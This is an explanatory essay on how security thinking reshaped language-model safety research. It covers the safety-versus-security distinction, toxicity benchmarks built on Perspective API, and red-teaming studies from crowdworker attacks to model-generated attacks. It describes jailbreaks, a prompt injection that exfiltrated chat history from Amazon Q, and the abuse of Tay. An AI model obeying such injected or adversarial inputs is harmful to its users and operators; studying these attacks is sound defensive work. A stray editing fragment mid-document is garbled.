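# How security thinking changed what language model safety research measures

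## Safety and security as two ways of thinking about harm

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on a very large amount of existing writing, which gives it grammar and general knowledge but also enables it to reproduce insults, falsehoods and dangerous instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have gone through a second round of training to shape how they answer.

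Part of that second round teaches the model to refuse some requests. Developers collect examples of these requests, show the model suitable replies and have people rate its answers. This training makes the model more likely to refuse and less likely to give a harmful answer. Many companies also add filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. Neither the training nor the filters are fully reliable, since training only changes probabilities and a request in an unusual form may still get an answer.

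A jailbreak is an input that a user enters to get a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user or operator. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which hidden instructions could make Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, produce links that, when clicked, sent the user's chat history to an attacker.

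A model can do harm by accident, as when it gives a patient the wrong dose, or because someone deliberately used it to cause harm. The accident framing, which belongs to safety engineering, treats harm as an unintended failure and measures how often it occurs in ordinary use. Security uses the attacker-centred framing, which assumes that someone is trying to cause harm and measures whether they can succeed. Both disciplines are much older than language models.

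### Accidents and saboteurs at a nuclear plant

In the older engineering usage, safety protects the world from the system's failures, and security protects the system from people. In *Safety Versus Security*, a 2023 conference paper on computer security in the nuclear industry, Clements and StJohn-Green quote a shorter version, which they trace to the software engineer Barry Boehm. For safety, "the system must not harm the world"; for security, "the world must not harm the system".

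The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues standards for nuclear plants, defines nuclear safety as proper operating conditions and the prevention of accidents. It defines nuclear security as the prevention and detection of, and response to, theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. According to the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), safety staff plan for earthquakes, burst pipes and operators who follow the wrong procedure, while security staff plan for people who deliberately try to get around the protective measures.

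The two jobs share a purpose, and some equipment serves both. A containment building holds radioactive material in during an accident and also shields the reactor from an assault. But the two can also conflict. A barrier that delays intruders can delay the fire brigade, or staff trying to get out. Safety engineers share their mistakes so that other plants can avoid them, while security staff limit knowledge of weaknesses to a small group. The IAEA advises plants to protect some detailed safety analyses, because a terrorist could use calculations of how an accident might happen.

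Safety and security planning start from different documents, according to the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023). For safety, the operator works out a design basis accident, a failure that the plant must withstand without unacceptable radiological effects, and the regulator reviews it. For security, the government sets a design basis threat, which specifies how many attackers to expect and what weapons, explosives, information and insider help they would have. Computer security uses a similar document, the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have.

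A plant needs both documents because an intelligent attacker can cause events that look improbable as accidents. Clements and StJohn-Green give the coordinated failure of redundant pumps as an example. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has three backup pumps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times, and a safety analyst may reasonably set the case aside. But an attacker who has reached the controls can stop all three at once.

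### What Qi and colleagues compare

Qi and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, applied this older distinction to AI. They compare safety and security by what each protects, which threat model it assumes, how it frames the problem, and how institutions govern it.

Qi and colleagues follow engineers in distinguishing AI safety from AI security by what each protects. AI safety aims to prevent harm to the outside world, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot producing toxic text. AI security protects particular properties of the system, such as the integrity of its training data or the confidentiality of private records in that data. A model's refusal behavior is another such property, so a security researcher may count a jailbreak as a failure even when the answer it produces is of little practical use. Often an attacker breaks a protected property, the system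 misbehaves, and somebody outside gets hurt, so Qi and colleagues regard security as, in many cases, a precondition of safety.

Threat models matter for judging whether a safeguard works. Security research assumes an adversary, while much safety research assumes none and studies badly specified goals or conditions that the training data did not cover. Qi and colleagues point out that refusal training reduces accidental harm, even though jailbreaks get round it with some regularity. They think critics who call the training worthless because of jailbreaks are confusing safety with security. They cite a parallel in image recognition, where Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that a defence attackers had bypassed still made classifiers considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption. A single "robustness" score would hide cases where a safeguard fails against attackers but still reduces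 accidental harm.

### One failure in a million

The third dimension, how each field frames the problem, bears most directly on measurement. Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker might be able to trigger a failure every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times.

Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million, and a tester runs 10,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or just under 1%. If no failures appear, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, but that is 300 times the true rate. The tester would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

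If someone who wants the model to fail learns the trigger, that person can send the one bad prompt repeatedly, and the model will fail each time. The same model then has a 100% failure rate on that person's prompts, solely because of how the prompts were chosen.

Both figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. A company whose service answers ten million ordinary prompts a day can expect about ten of these failures daily, weigh the harm each one does, and decide whether to pay for a fix. The one-in-a-million figure is nearly useless to someone worried about a deliberate attacker, because attackers do not pick their prompts at random. Security researchers therefore search for the worst input they can find, while safety researchers estimate how often failures occur.

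Qi and colleagues express the same split in the notation of machine learning. Write L(θ, x) for the loss, which measures how badly a model with settings θ does on input x. Safety work usually looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over inputs from a fixed distribution. Refusal training is an example of this average-case approach, since developers gather a large set of forbidden requests and lower the probability that the model answers them. Security work looks for the θ that minimises the largest loss over all inputs available to the attacker. This worst-case standard is harsher, because a defence can improve the average gradually, but security researchers often largely dismiss it once a single attack designed against it succeeds.

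The two goals can also conflict. Training an image classifier to withstand the worst inputs can lower its accuracy on normal ones, so improving security may reduce safety.

The attacker in the example already knows the trigger, but somebody has to find it first. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on cybersecurity in safety-related electrical systems, breaks that process into stages. While nobody knows of a flaw, the chance of harm is just the chance of an accident. It stays the same if someone learns of the flaw but has no way to trigger it. Once a working method exists, the chance of harm rises enormously and depends on who has a motive and who has access. The chapter concludes that "probability" is the wrong notion for security risk.

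People can estimate the odds that somebody will find and use a flaw, but they can't get those odds from a count of ordinary failures. In 2010 the IAEA described probabilistic techniques as difficult to apply to nuclear security, but by 2023 it reported that elements of them were becoming useful there. A worst-case search can prove that a bad input exists, but finding none is only weak evidence that there are none, and neither result shows how many ordinary users come to harm.

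### Separate money, separate liability

In governance, the last of the four dimensions, the split appears in research funding. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme expressly excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", as Qi and colleagues report. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded that kind of work through its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. A team studying both how a model fails by accident and how it fails under attack could not have funded the whole project through the science foundation's programme.

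Leaving either safety or security implicit has had consequences in other fields. American makers of medical devices worked under a risk management framework for safety, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues see a similar imbalance in AI developers' documents. In one of the 2023 technical reports on Meta's Llama models, the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never in reference to attacks on the model. Word counts are crude evidence, but a gap this large is hard to explain as a matter of style.

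Legal liability may also depend on the distinction between safety and security. Under US law, a company that releases a model with no safeguards could be liable for the harm that follows. If the company followed good practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is unsettled, partly because nobody has established what counts as adequate protection against jailbreaks.

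### Which word contains the other

Researchers disagree on how the two terms relate, and Qi and colleagues found several incompatible positions in print. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concentrated on accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field. A 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues counted many security problems as part of AI safety. Joseph Thacker, writing from a security perspective, classed safety as part of AI security, while Heidy Khlaaf treated alignment, systems safety and security as three separate concepts. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats safety and security as complementary parts of one framework. Governments have added their own definitions.

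Before the confusion appeared in AI, *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) had found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" varied considerably from one engineering context to another. Spanish, Russian, Swedish and several other languages use a single word for both ideas. Clements and StJohn-Green imagine a manager who turns down a security budget because there is already a budget for "seguridad", the Spanish word for both.

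Merging the terms raises two opposite worries. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and assume this covers attackers, while the officials who draft the rules understand safety narrowly and leave attackers out. Clements and StJohn-Green fear that safety will absorb security, and that the habit of thinking like an adversary will be lost in a discipline built on scheduled reviews. Both worries are reasonable, but they depend on whether anyone is explicitly assigned to look for attacks and whether anyone is assigned to count accidents, not on which term is used.

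*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes drawing the boundary at intent. Under its definitions, a system is safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

Their analogy comes from sending messages. Noise on a line can garble a message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. The receiver repeats the computation and checks that the numbers match. This catches random errors but doesn't stop an attacker who rewrites the message, because the attacker can compute a new checksum for the new text. The sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the receiver performs much the same check.

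For chatbots, Lin and colleagues assign false statements and toxic or discriminatory output to safety, and jailbreaks and deliberate misuse to security. (They often use "prompt injection" for what others would call a jailbreak.) The boundary is less clear in practice. A person who plainly asks for help with a crime, without any trick, has malicious intent, so the case should belong to security. But the defense against this request is refusal training, which Lin and colleagues list among the tools of safety.

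text's paper title, if any, and this title has none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Their safety category is also very broad, running from biased decisions to human extinction, and the main thing these harms have in common may be the absence of an attacker. The people who study them seldom work together. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community.

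### Tay and the bored user

The test of intent is hardest to apply when nobody involved is a criminal. In March 2016, before models were trained to refuse requests, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot that imitated the conversation of a young American woman. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that on its first day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages in response to users' questions. A later account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, adds that a few hours after the launch someone posted a link to Tay on the message board 4chan and urged others to flood the chatbot with abuse. Many of them used a "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat whatever a user typed. Microsoft suspended the account, and a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry'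 for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

On the boundary that Lin and colleagues draw, the organised group looks like a set of attackers and the episode like a security failure. But a bored user who had never seen the message board might also have typed something vile after "repeat after me" and laughed at the result. That user would have stolen nothing, broken into nothing and used a function that Microsoft had left in the product. Lin and colleagues count harm from foreseeable, non-hostile use as a safety matter, and it is easy to foresee that people will tease a chatbot. The input, the output and the effect on readers may all be the same as in the organised group's case. Only the user's state of mind differs, and Microsoft could not determine that from its logs.

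Qi and colleagues put Tay in a grey area, among cases where casual users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. The label still matters, because if a court accepts that a deliberate attack can break the link between a company and the harm, calling the incident a "coordinated effort" rather than a "design flaw" shifts responsibility from the company towards the users.

For measurement, a person's motive matters less than how they chose the input. The organised group and the bored user both chose words that would make Tay misbehave, and a failure rate from ordinary conversation does not describe people who choose their words that way. If Microsoft had estimated such a rate before the launch, it would have been out of date within hours, once people who wanted to see Tay fail had the link to its account.

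## Accidents and the harm rate in ordinary use

In June 2016, three months after Microsoft suspended Tay, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of research problems about AI accidents. The paper defined accidents in two ways, neither of which involves an attacker. The first is "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when a system's builders give it the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make some other technical mistake. The second is looser and covers any case where a system designed for a particular task produces harmful results that its designer did not expect.

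"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot as its running example and sorts five kinds of accident by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision. Or the objective may be right but too time-consuming to check often. The robot should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Or the robot may learn badly, by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet or by using office habits on a factory floor.

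Amodei and colleagues set aside privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, which they supported as research topics but treated as separate from accidents. A longer list near the end of the paper adds transparency and abuse. In a footnote, they class a criminal fooling a face recognition system as a security problem, because the criminal is attacking a legitimate system, and a criminal training a program to break into websites as abuse. A jailbreak fits neither description well, because the user attacks a legitimate system to misuse it. They also thought that systems which only make recommendations to people usually have limited potential for harm, so a program that only writes text would presumably have worried them little.

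### Real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with real failures. (The workshop paper appeared in 2024, but its newest references date from 2020.) Its examples of accidents during learning are two fatal car crashes. In both, the human safeguard failed for reasons that had little to do with the learning algorithm. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behavior, although they could. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system but had come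 to rely on it too heavily.

Their example for expensive oversight is a cancer treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and no doctor there became confident enough to use it on patients.

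Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which exposed subscribers' private records and led to a lawsuit. Amodei and colleagues could fairly reply that they had set privacy aside. But the case also shows a problem with the word "unintended" in their 2016 definition of an accident. Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may know its product hurts somebody else and go ahead because the company benefits. Such a harm is neither an accident under that definition nor an attack.

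Raji and Dobbe concluded that Amodei and colleagues had left ordinary engineering mistakes out of their taxonomy and paid too little attention to people other than the designer. They wanted researchers to derive safety problems from real cases and to involve the people affected. Their criticism broadened the idea of an accident but still did not involve an attacker. Neither group set out to measure how often accidents happen.

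### Counting toxic text

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, came to measure a harm rate separately. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) studied how often language models produce racist, sexist or otherwise abusive text, a problem it called "toxic degeneration". It built on earlier studies of bias and abusive language and did not cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a yearly survey of the field, listed the test under "Technical AI Ethics", beside tests for bias. The label "accident-style" is retrospective, but it fits because nobody in the experiment is trying to cause the harm.

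The test uses Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained the model on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A random sample would have contained very few toxic sentences, so they divided the range of toxicity scores into four equal bands and drew 25,000 sentences from each. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half, kept the first half as a prompt and scored the halves separately. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more, which they counted as toxic, and about 77,000 scored less.

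They then had a language model write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. The continuations differ because a model picks each token partly at random. Perspective scored each continuation without the prompt.

Two metrics summarise the scores. Write s(i, j) for the score of continuation j to prompt i, and N for the number of prompts:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

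Toxicity probability = (1/N) × (the number of prompts i for which maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.5)

The first metric takes the worst continuation for each prompt and averages those worst scores. The second is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. Here is a small example with invented scores, using four prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | At least 0.5? |
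|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.05, 0.62 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.22 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 0.12, 0.91, 0.40, 0.07 | 0.91 | Yes |
| D | 0.05, 0.03, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.11 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30 + 0.91 + 0.11) / 4, or 0.485. The toxicity probability is 2/4, or 0.5. Yet only two of the 16 continuations (12.5%) are toxic, and the average score is about 0.22.

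Gehman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They also tested a model called CTRL in two settings, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
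| CTRL (web) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

All five models had a toxicity probability near or above 0.5 on non-toxic prompts. This metric is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25. At a toxicity probability of 0.5, the share of continuations that are toxic could be anywhere from 2%, if half the prompts produced one toxic continuation each, to 50%, if all 25 continuations of those prompts were toxic.

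More than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the harmless openings of sentences that a person finished in a toxic way. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did, so at least 27,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts came from toxic sentences. A model that had learned to continue web text faithfully would finish some of these prompts in a toxic way too. The test shows that models produce toxic text without an openly toxic prompt, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens to an ordinary user.

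### A worst case with nobody attacking

Both metrics are based on the worst of 25 attempts, so they already contain a worst-case element. More attempts raise the result even if the model doesn't change. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity without a prompt was 0.44 over 25 attempts and 0.65 over 100. Results from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of attempts. The same problem affects attack statistics that use repeated sampling.

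However, the maximum accounts only for the model's own randomness. Gehman and colleagues then averaged over the prompts, whereas an attacker would look for the most damaging prompt and use it. Wallace and colleagues had already found in 2019 that nonsensical strings of text could trigger toxic output from GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues stressed that their own prompts, by contrast, were "naturally occurring".

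Gehman and colleagues later looked for the worst prompts and found 1,225 that had drawn at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for toxicity from each of the five models. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while some of the innocuous ones ended on an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase. They marked all 1,225 as a challenging subset in the published data, and later researchers often used only that subset.

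### How developers used the test

Model developers soon adopted the method. In 2021 Google's researchers used it on GLaM, a language model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They drew 10,000 prompts at random from the set, sampled 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each and scored them with Perspective. They then compared how the toxicity of GLaM's continuations and of the original human ones varied with the toxicity of the prompt. The human continuations became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more so, because the toxicity in these sentences is usually in one half. The toxicity of GLaM's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Even for mild prompts, a batch of 25 was very likely to contain at least one toxic continuation. The researchers thought that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably already be a serious problem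 for a product.

Perspective can't score an empty text, so the GLaM paper gave empty continuations a toxicity of zero, on the grounds that one could represent a chatbot declining to respond. By that rule, a model that never answered anything would get a perfect score. The test didn't penalize over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, and this mattered more once chatbots learned to refuse.

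Success meant a low rate of harmful output over a fixed set of prompts. Gehman and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23 by training it further on non-toxic text. Blocking a list of swearwords reduced it only to 0.43. A year later, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reported that combining several methods reduced the toxicity probability of one of DeepMind's own models from 0.44 to 0.01.

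The test assumed a user who types half a sentence and accepts whatever the model returns. This user does not rephrase the prompt after a dull answer, swap tips with other users or want the model to fail. Gehman and colleagues had in mind autocomplete tools, such as those that finish sentences in emails, and the assumption is reasonable for them. It is less reasonable for a public chatbot, as Tay's first day had shown. The prompts also came from English pages popular on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male, and the GLaM researchers warned that results might not carry over to other kinds of text.

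### What the scores measured

These results depend on Perspective's toxicity scores. Gehman and colleagues checked the scores by hand on two samples of 100 texts, and agreed with them for 88% of the human-written documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. They also warned that such tools rely heavily on individual words, and so overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities or uses African American English.

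Welbl and colleagues ran a larger check, with at least three human raters for every sample. On average, human and automatic scores rose and fell together, and the raters judged the detoxified models to be less toxic. But after strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. For one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

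The cut at 20 tokens also caused errors, since it could shorten a longer word to "ass". When Welbl and colleagues prompted their standard model with tweets, the toxicity probability was 0.72 for tweets in African American English and 0.59 for the comparison group, but human raters found about the same toxicity in the continuations for both groups.

The false alarms are partly due to how rare toxic text is in what a model writes. Gehman and colleagues treated a score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw had normalised the scores on a balanced set of texts, half toxic and half not. On that set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, but the continuations otherwise resemble the texts in the balanced set, the same score means odds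 of 9 × 2 to 98, or a probability of about 16%. As developers remove toxic text, false alarms make up a growing share of what Perspective still flags, so the score is least reliable for the models it rates least toxic.

Lowering toxicity scores could also make a model worse at predicting text. Welbl and colleagues removed 78% of the training documents to make their most heavily filtered model, which then predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened most on text by and about marginalised groups. They had used Perspective both to filter the training data and to score the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues found this circularity throughout the field and argue that it hides errors. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, the filter removes it from the training data, and a model that never writes in that dialect gets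 a better score.

Perspective also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, scored the original prompts again in February 2023. The number scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the prompts were the same. Jigsaw had retrained its model in the meantime, often without telling users.

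Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the stored output of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that was only about six months old. HELM's main toxicity metric is the share of continuations that Perspective classifies as toxic. Rescoring changed this share for 13 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved from 35th place to 23rd. A researcher who compared a new model with an older published figure could have mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective for an improvement in the model.

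Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They conclude that it was never fit for the central role it acquired. They concede that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. Judging by the human ratings, a large drop in the toxicity probability usually meant that a model had become less abusive. Differences of a few points, and comparisons between studies from different years, meant very little.

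### The test in 2026

Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to a replacement. After that nobody will be able to score new text with it, though Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Some researchers had already switched. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as the judge because Perspective's scores changed between versions. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a language model can change too, and ask researchers who use one to publish its settings and instructions.

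RealToxicityPrompts has also lost its place in the main comparison of developers. In April 2024 Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024) listed it among the benchmarks that Stanford's team compared across companies. Two years later Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracked nine safety and responsibility benchmarks for leading models, and RealToxicityPrompts was not one of them. The report classes four of the nine as measures of security. Most of its table of results is empty because developers seldom publish results on such shared tests, even when they test internally. The table is therefore weak evidence of which tests companies run, though it is good evidence of what Stanford's team thought worth tracking.

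Academic researchers still use the prompts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) keeps the 20-token continuations and runs the challenging subset on a version of GPT-2. It uses models without safety training because they are more likely to produce toxic text.

Other recent work has moved the test towards the attacker-centred framing. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) runs about 1,200 of the toxic prompts under three sets of standing instructions. One tells the model to continue the text, another forbids toxic output even if the user asks for it, and the third orders the model to be toxic and violent. Perspective still scores the output, but under the third set a high score may only mean that the model followed its instructions.

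The description of the prompts has changed too. Gehman and colleagues made them by cutting sentences from web pages in half, and picked out the challenging subset only after seeing what five models generated from them, but *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) calls that subset a collection of prompts "intentionally designed" to elicit toxic or harmful text.

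## Red teaming and how the word reached language models

In red teaming, someone plays the adversary and writes inputs to make a system fail. People did this long before language models existed. As the practice moved from one field to the next, they attacked different things and counted different results as findings.

### From war games to computer networks

The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In Cold War exercises, the red team played the Soviet Union and the blue team played the United States. The red team attacked a plan, and its findings were weaknesses in the plan or mistaken assumptions behind it.

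In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation hires or keeps on staff to break into its own network and report the routes that worked. The team may have a specific objective, such as copying a protected file. Feffer and colleagues distinguish this from penetration testing, in which experts look for holes in a computer system, whereas a red team starts from an adversary and asks what that adversary could exploit. Feffer and colleagues also cite Wood and Duggan's warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may make people share less about the weaknesses they know of.

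A red team attacking a chatbot tries to make it produce a particular kind of text, such as an offensive sentence. People disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, while they rarely dispute whether an intruder got a file from a computer system. The team therefore needs a judge, which can be a person, word list, classifier or model, to decide whether a reply counts as a successful attack.

### Build it, break it, fix it

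The slogan "build it, break it, fix it" shows one route from computer security into chatbot research. In 2016 Ruef and colleagues used it for a way of writing secure programs. A year later Ettinger and colleagues borrowed the first two steps for language processing. One team built systems that analysed sentences, for instance to tell praise from complaint, and another wrote sentences to expose the systems' faults.

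Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) credit both groups in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. The team, most of whom worked at Facebook, restored the fixing step and replaced the researchers with crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks. The crowdworkers attacked a classifier that labelled messages as safe or offensive. The team had trained its first version on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

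Workers tried to "beat the system" by submitting messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. A message counted as offensive if it would be unsuitable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. Each success earned a point with no cash value. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and opened a new round, in which a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. The researchers ran three rounds. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

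About 18% of the comparison messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, versus 2.6% of the attackers' messages in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The attackers relied more on negation and on figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", which contain no offensive word.

The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages it caught with the share of the messages it flagged that were offensive. A perfect score is 100.

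| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Messages written with no classifier to beat | Messages written to beat a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Retrained on the comparison messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Retrained on the adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

A researcher who had tested only on the comparison messages would have seen the score of 88.0 and missed the 41.8. Training on attacks improved the score against attacks and lowered scores on everything else by a few points. But the original classifier was bound to score zero on the adversarial set, because a message entered that set only if that classifier had missed it. The final classifier's 67.6 is probably too high, because workers had aimed those messages at earlier versions and nobody had yet tried to beat the final one.

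### One model attacks another

Dinan's crowdworkers attacked a filter, but by 2021 Xu and colleagues were paying people to attack chatbots directly and had collected about 5,000 conversations. Human attackers are expensive and think of a limited range of attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate the attacks instead. The paper opens with Microsoft's admission that it had made "a critical oversight" over the attack on Tay. Perez, Huang and colleagues wanted to find such oversights before a chatbot reached the public.

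In "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models", one language model writes questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier judges whether each answer is offensive. The attacking model was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. Prompted only for questions to ask someone, Gopher produced 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

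Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The most successful version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because training had led it to repeat one kind of question that worked.

Both percentages describe the same chatbot. The 3.7% resembles a harm rate for small talk, though a model wrote the questions and real users may ask different ones. The 40% shows how often an attacker can succeed after finding a single weak spot. A version of the question-writing model trained with a stronger penalty for drifting from ordinary questions had a success rate between the two, and its questions were about as varied and difficult as those written by Xu's paid attackers.

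The automated attack drew familiar kinds of harm from the chatbot, which insulted users, repeated discriminatory jokes and made sexual remarks. In further tests it leaked text from its training data, gave out real phone numbers as its own and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. Perez and colleagues asked for well-formed questions, rather than the nonsense strings of earlier attacks, so that the failures would resemble ones users might meet. They treated a test that draws no harmful replies as evidence only that the model is probably low-risk for questions of that kind.

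### What 324 crowdworkers looked for

Anthropic ran a much larger exercise with people, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks. They told the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested some topics. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers chose to let the workers decide what counted as "harmful." At the end of a conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and on average they reported success about 35% of the time.

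The workers did not know which model they were attacking. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- A plain language model, given one sample conversation so that it would behave like a chatbot.
- A prompted model, given 14 sample conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behavior.
- A rejection sampling model, which wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
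- A model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which had learned to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

The study's main result is that the RLHF models became harder to red team as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend with size. This result rests on the scoring model's ratings, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The RLHF models had also been trained to raise the same score that was used to measure them, a circularity much like the one Hartmann and colleagues criticised in work with Perspective. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to red team, apparently because they tended to be evasive.

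The two ways of measuring gave different results for the prompted model. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that the 14 sample conversations made a model less toxic on fixed tests. The same safeguard made no discernible difference when people were trying to get harmful responses. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts of RealToxicityPrompts may be less adversarial than a determined person.

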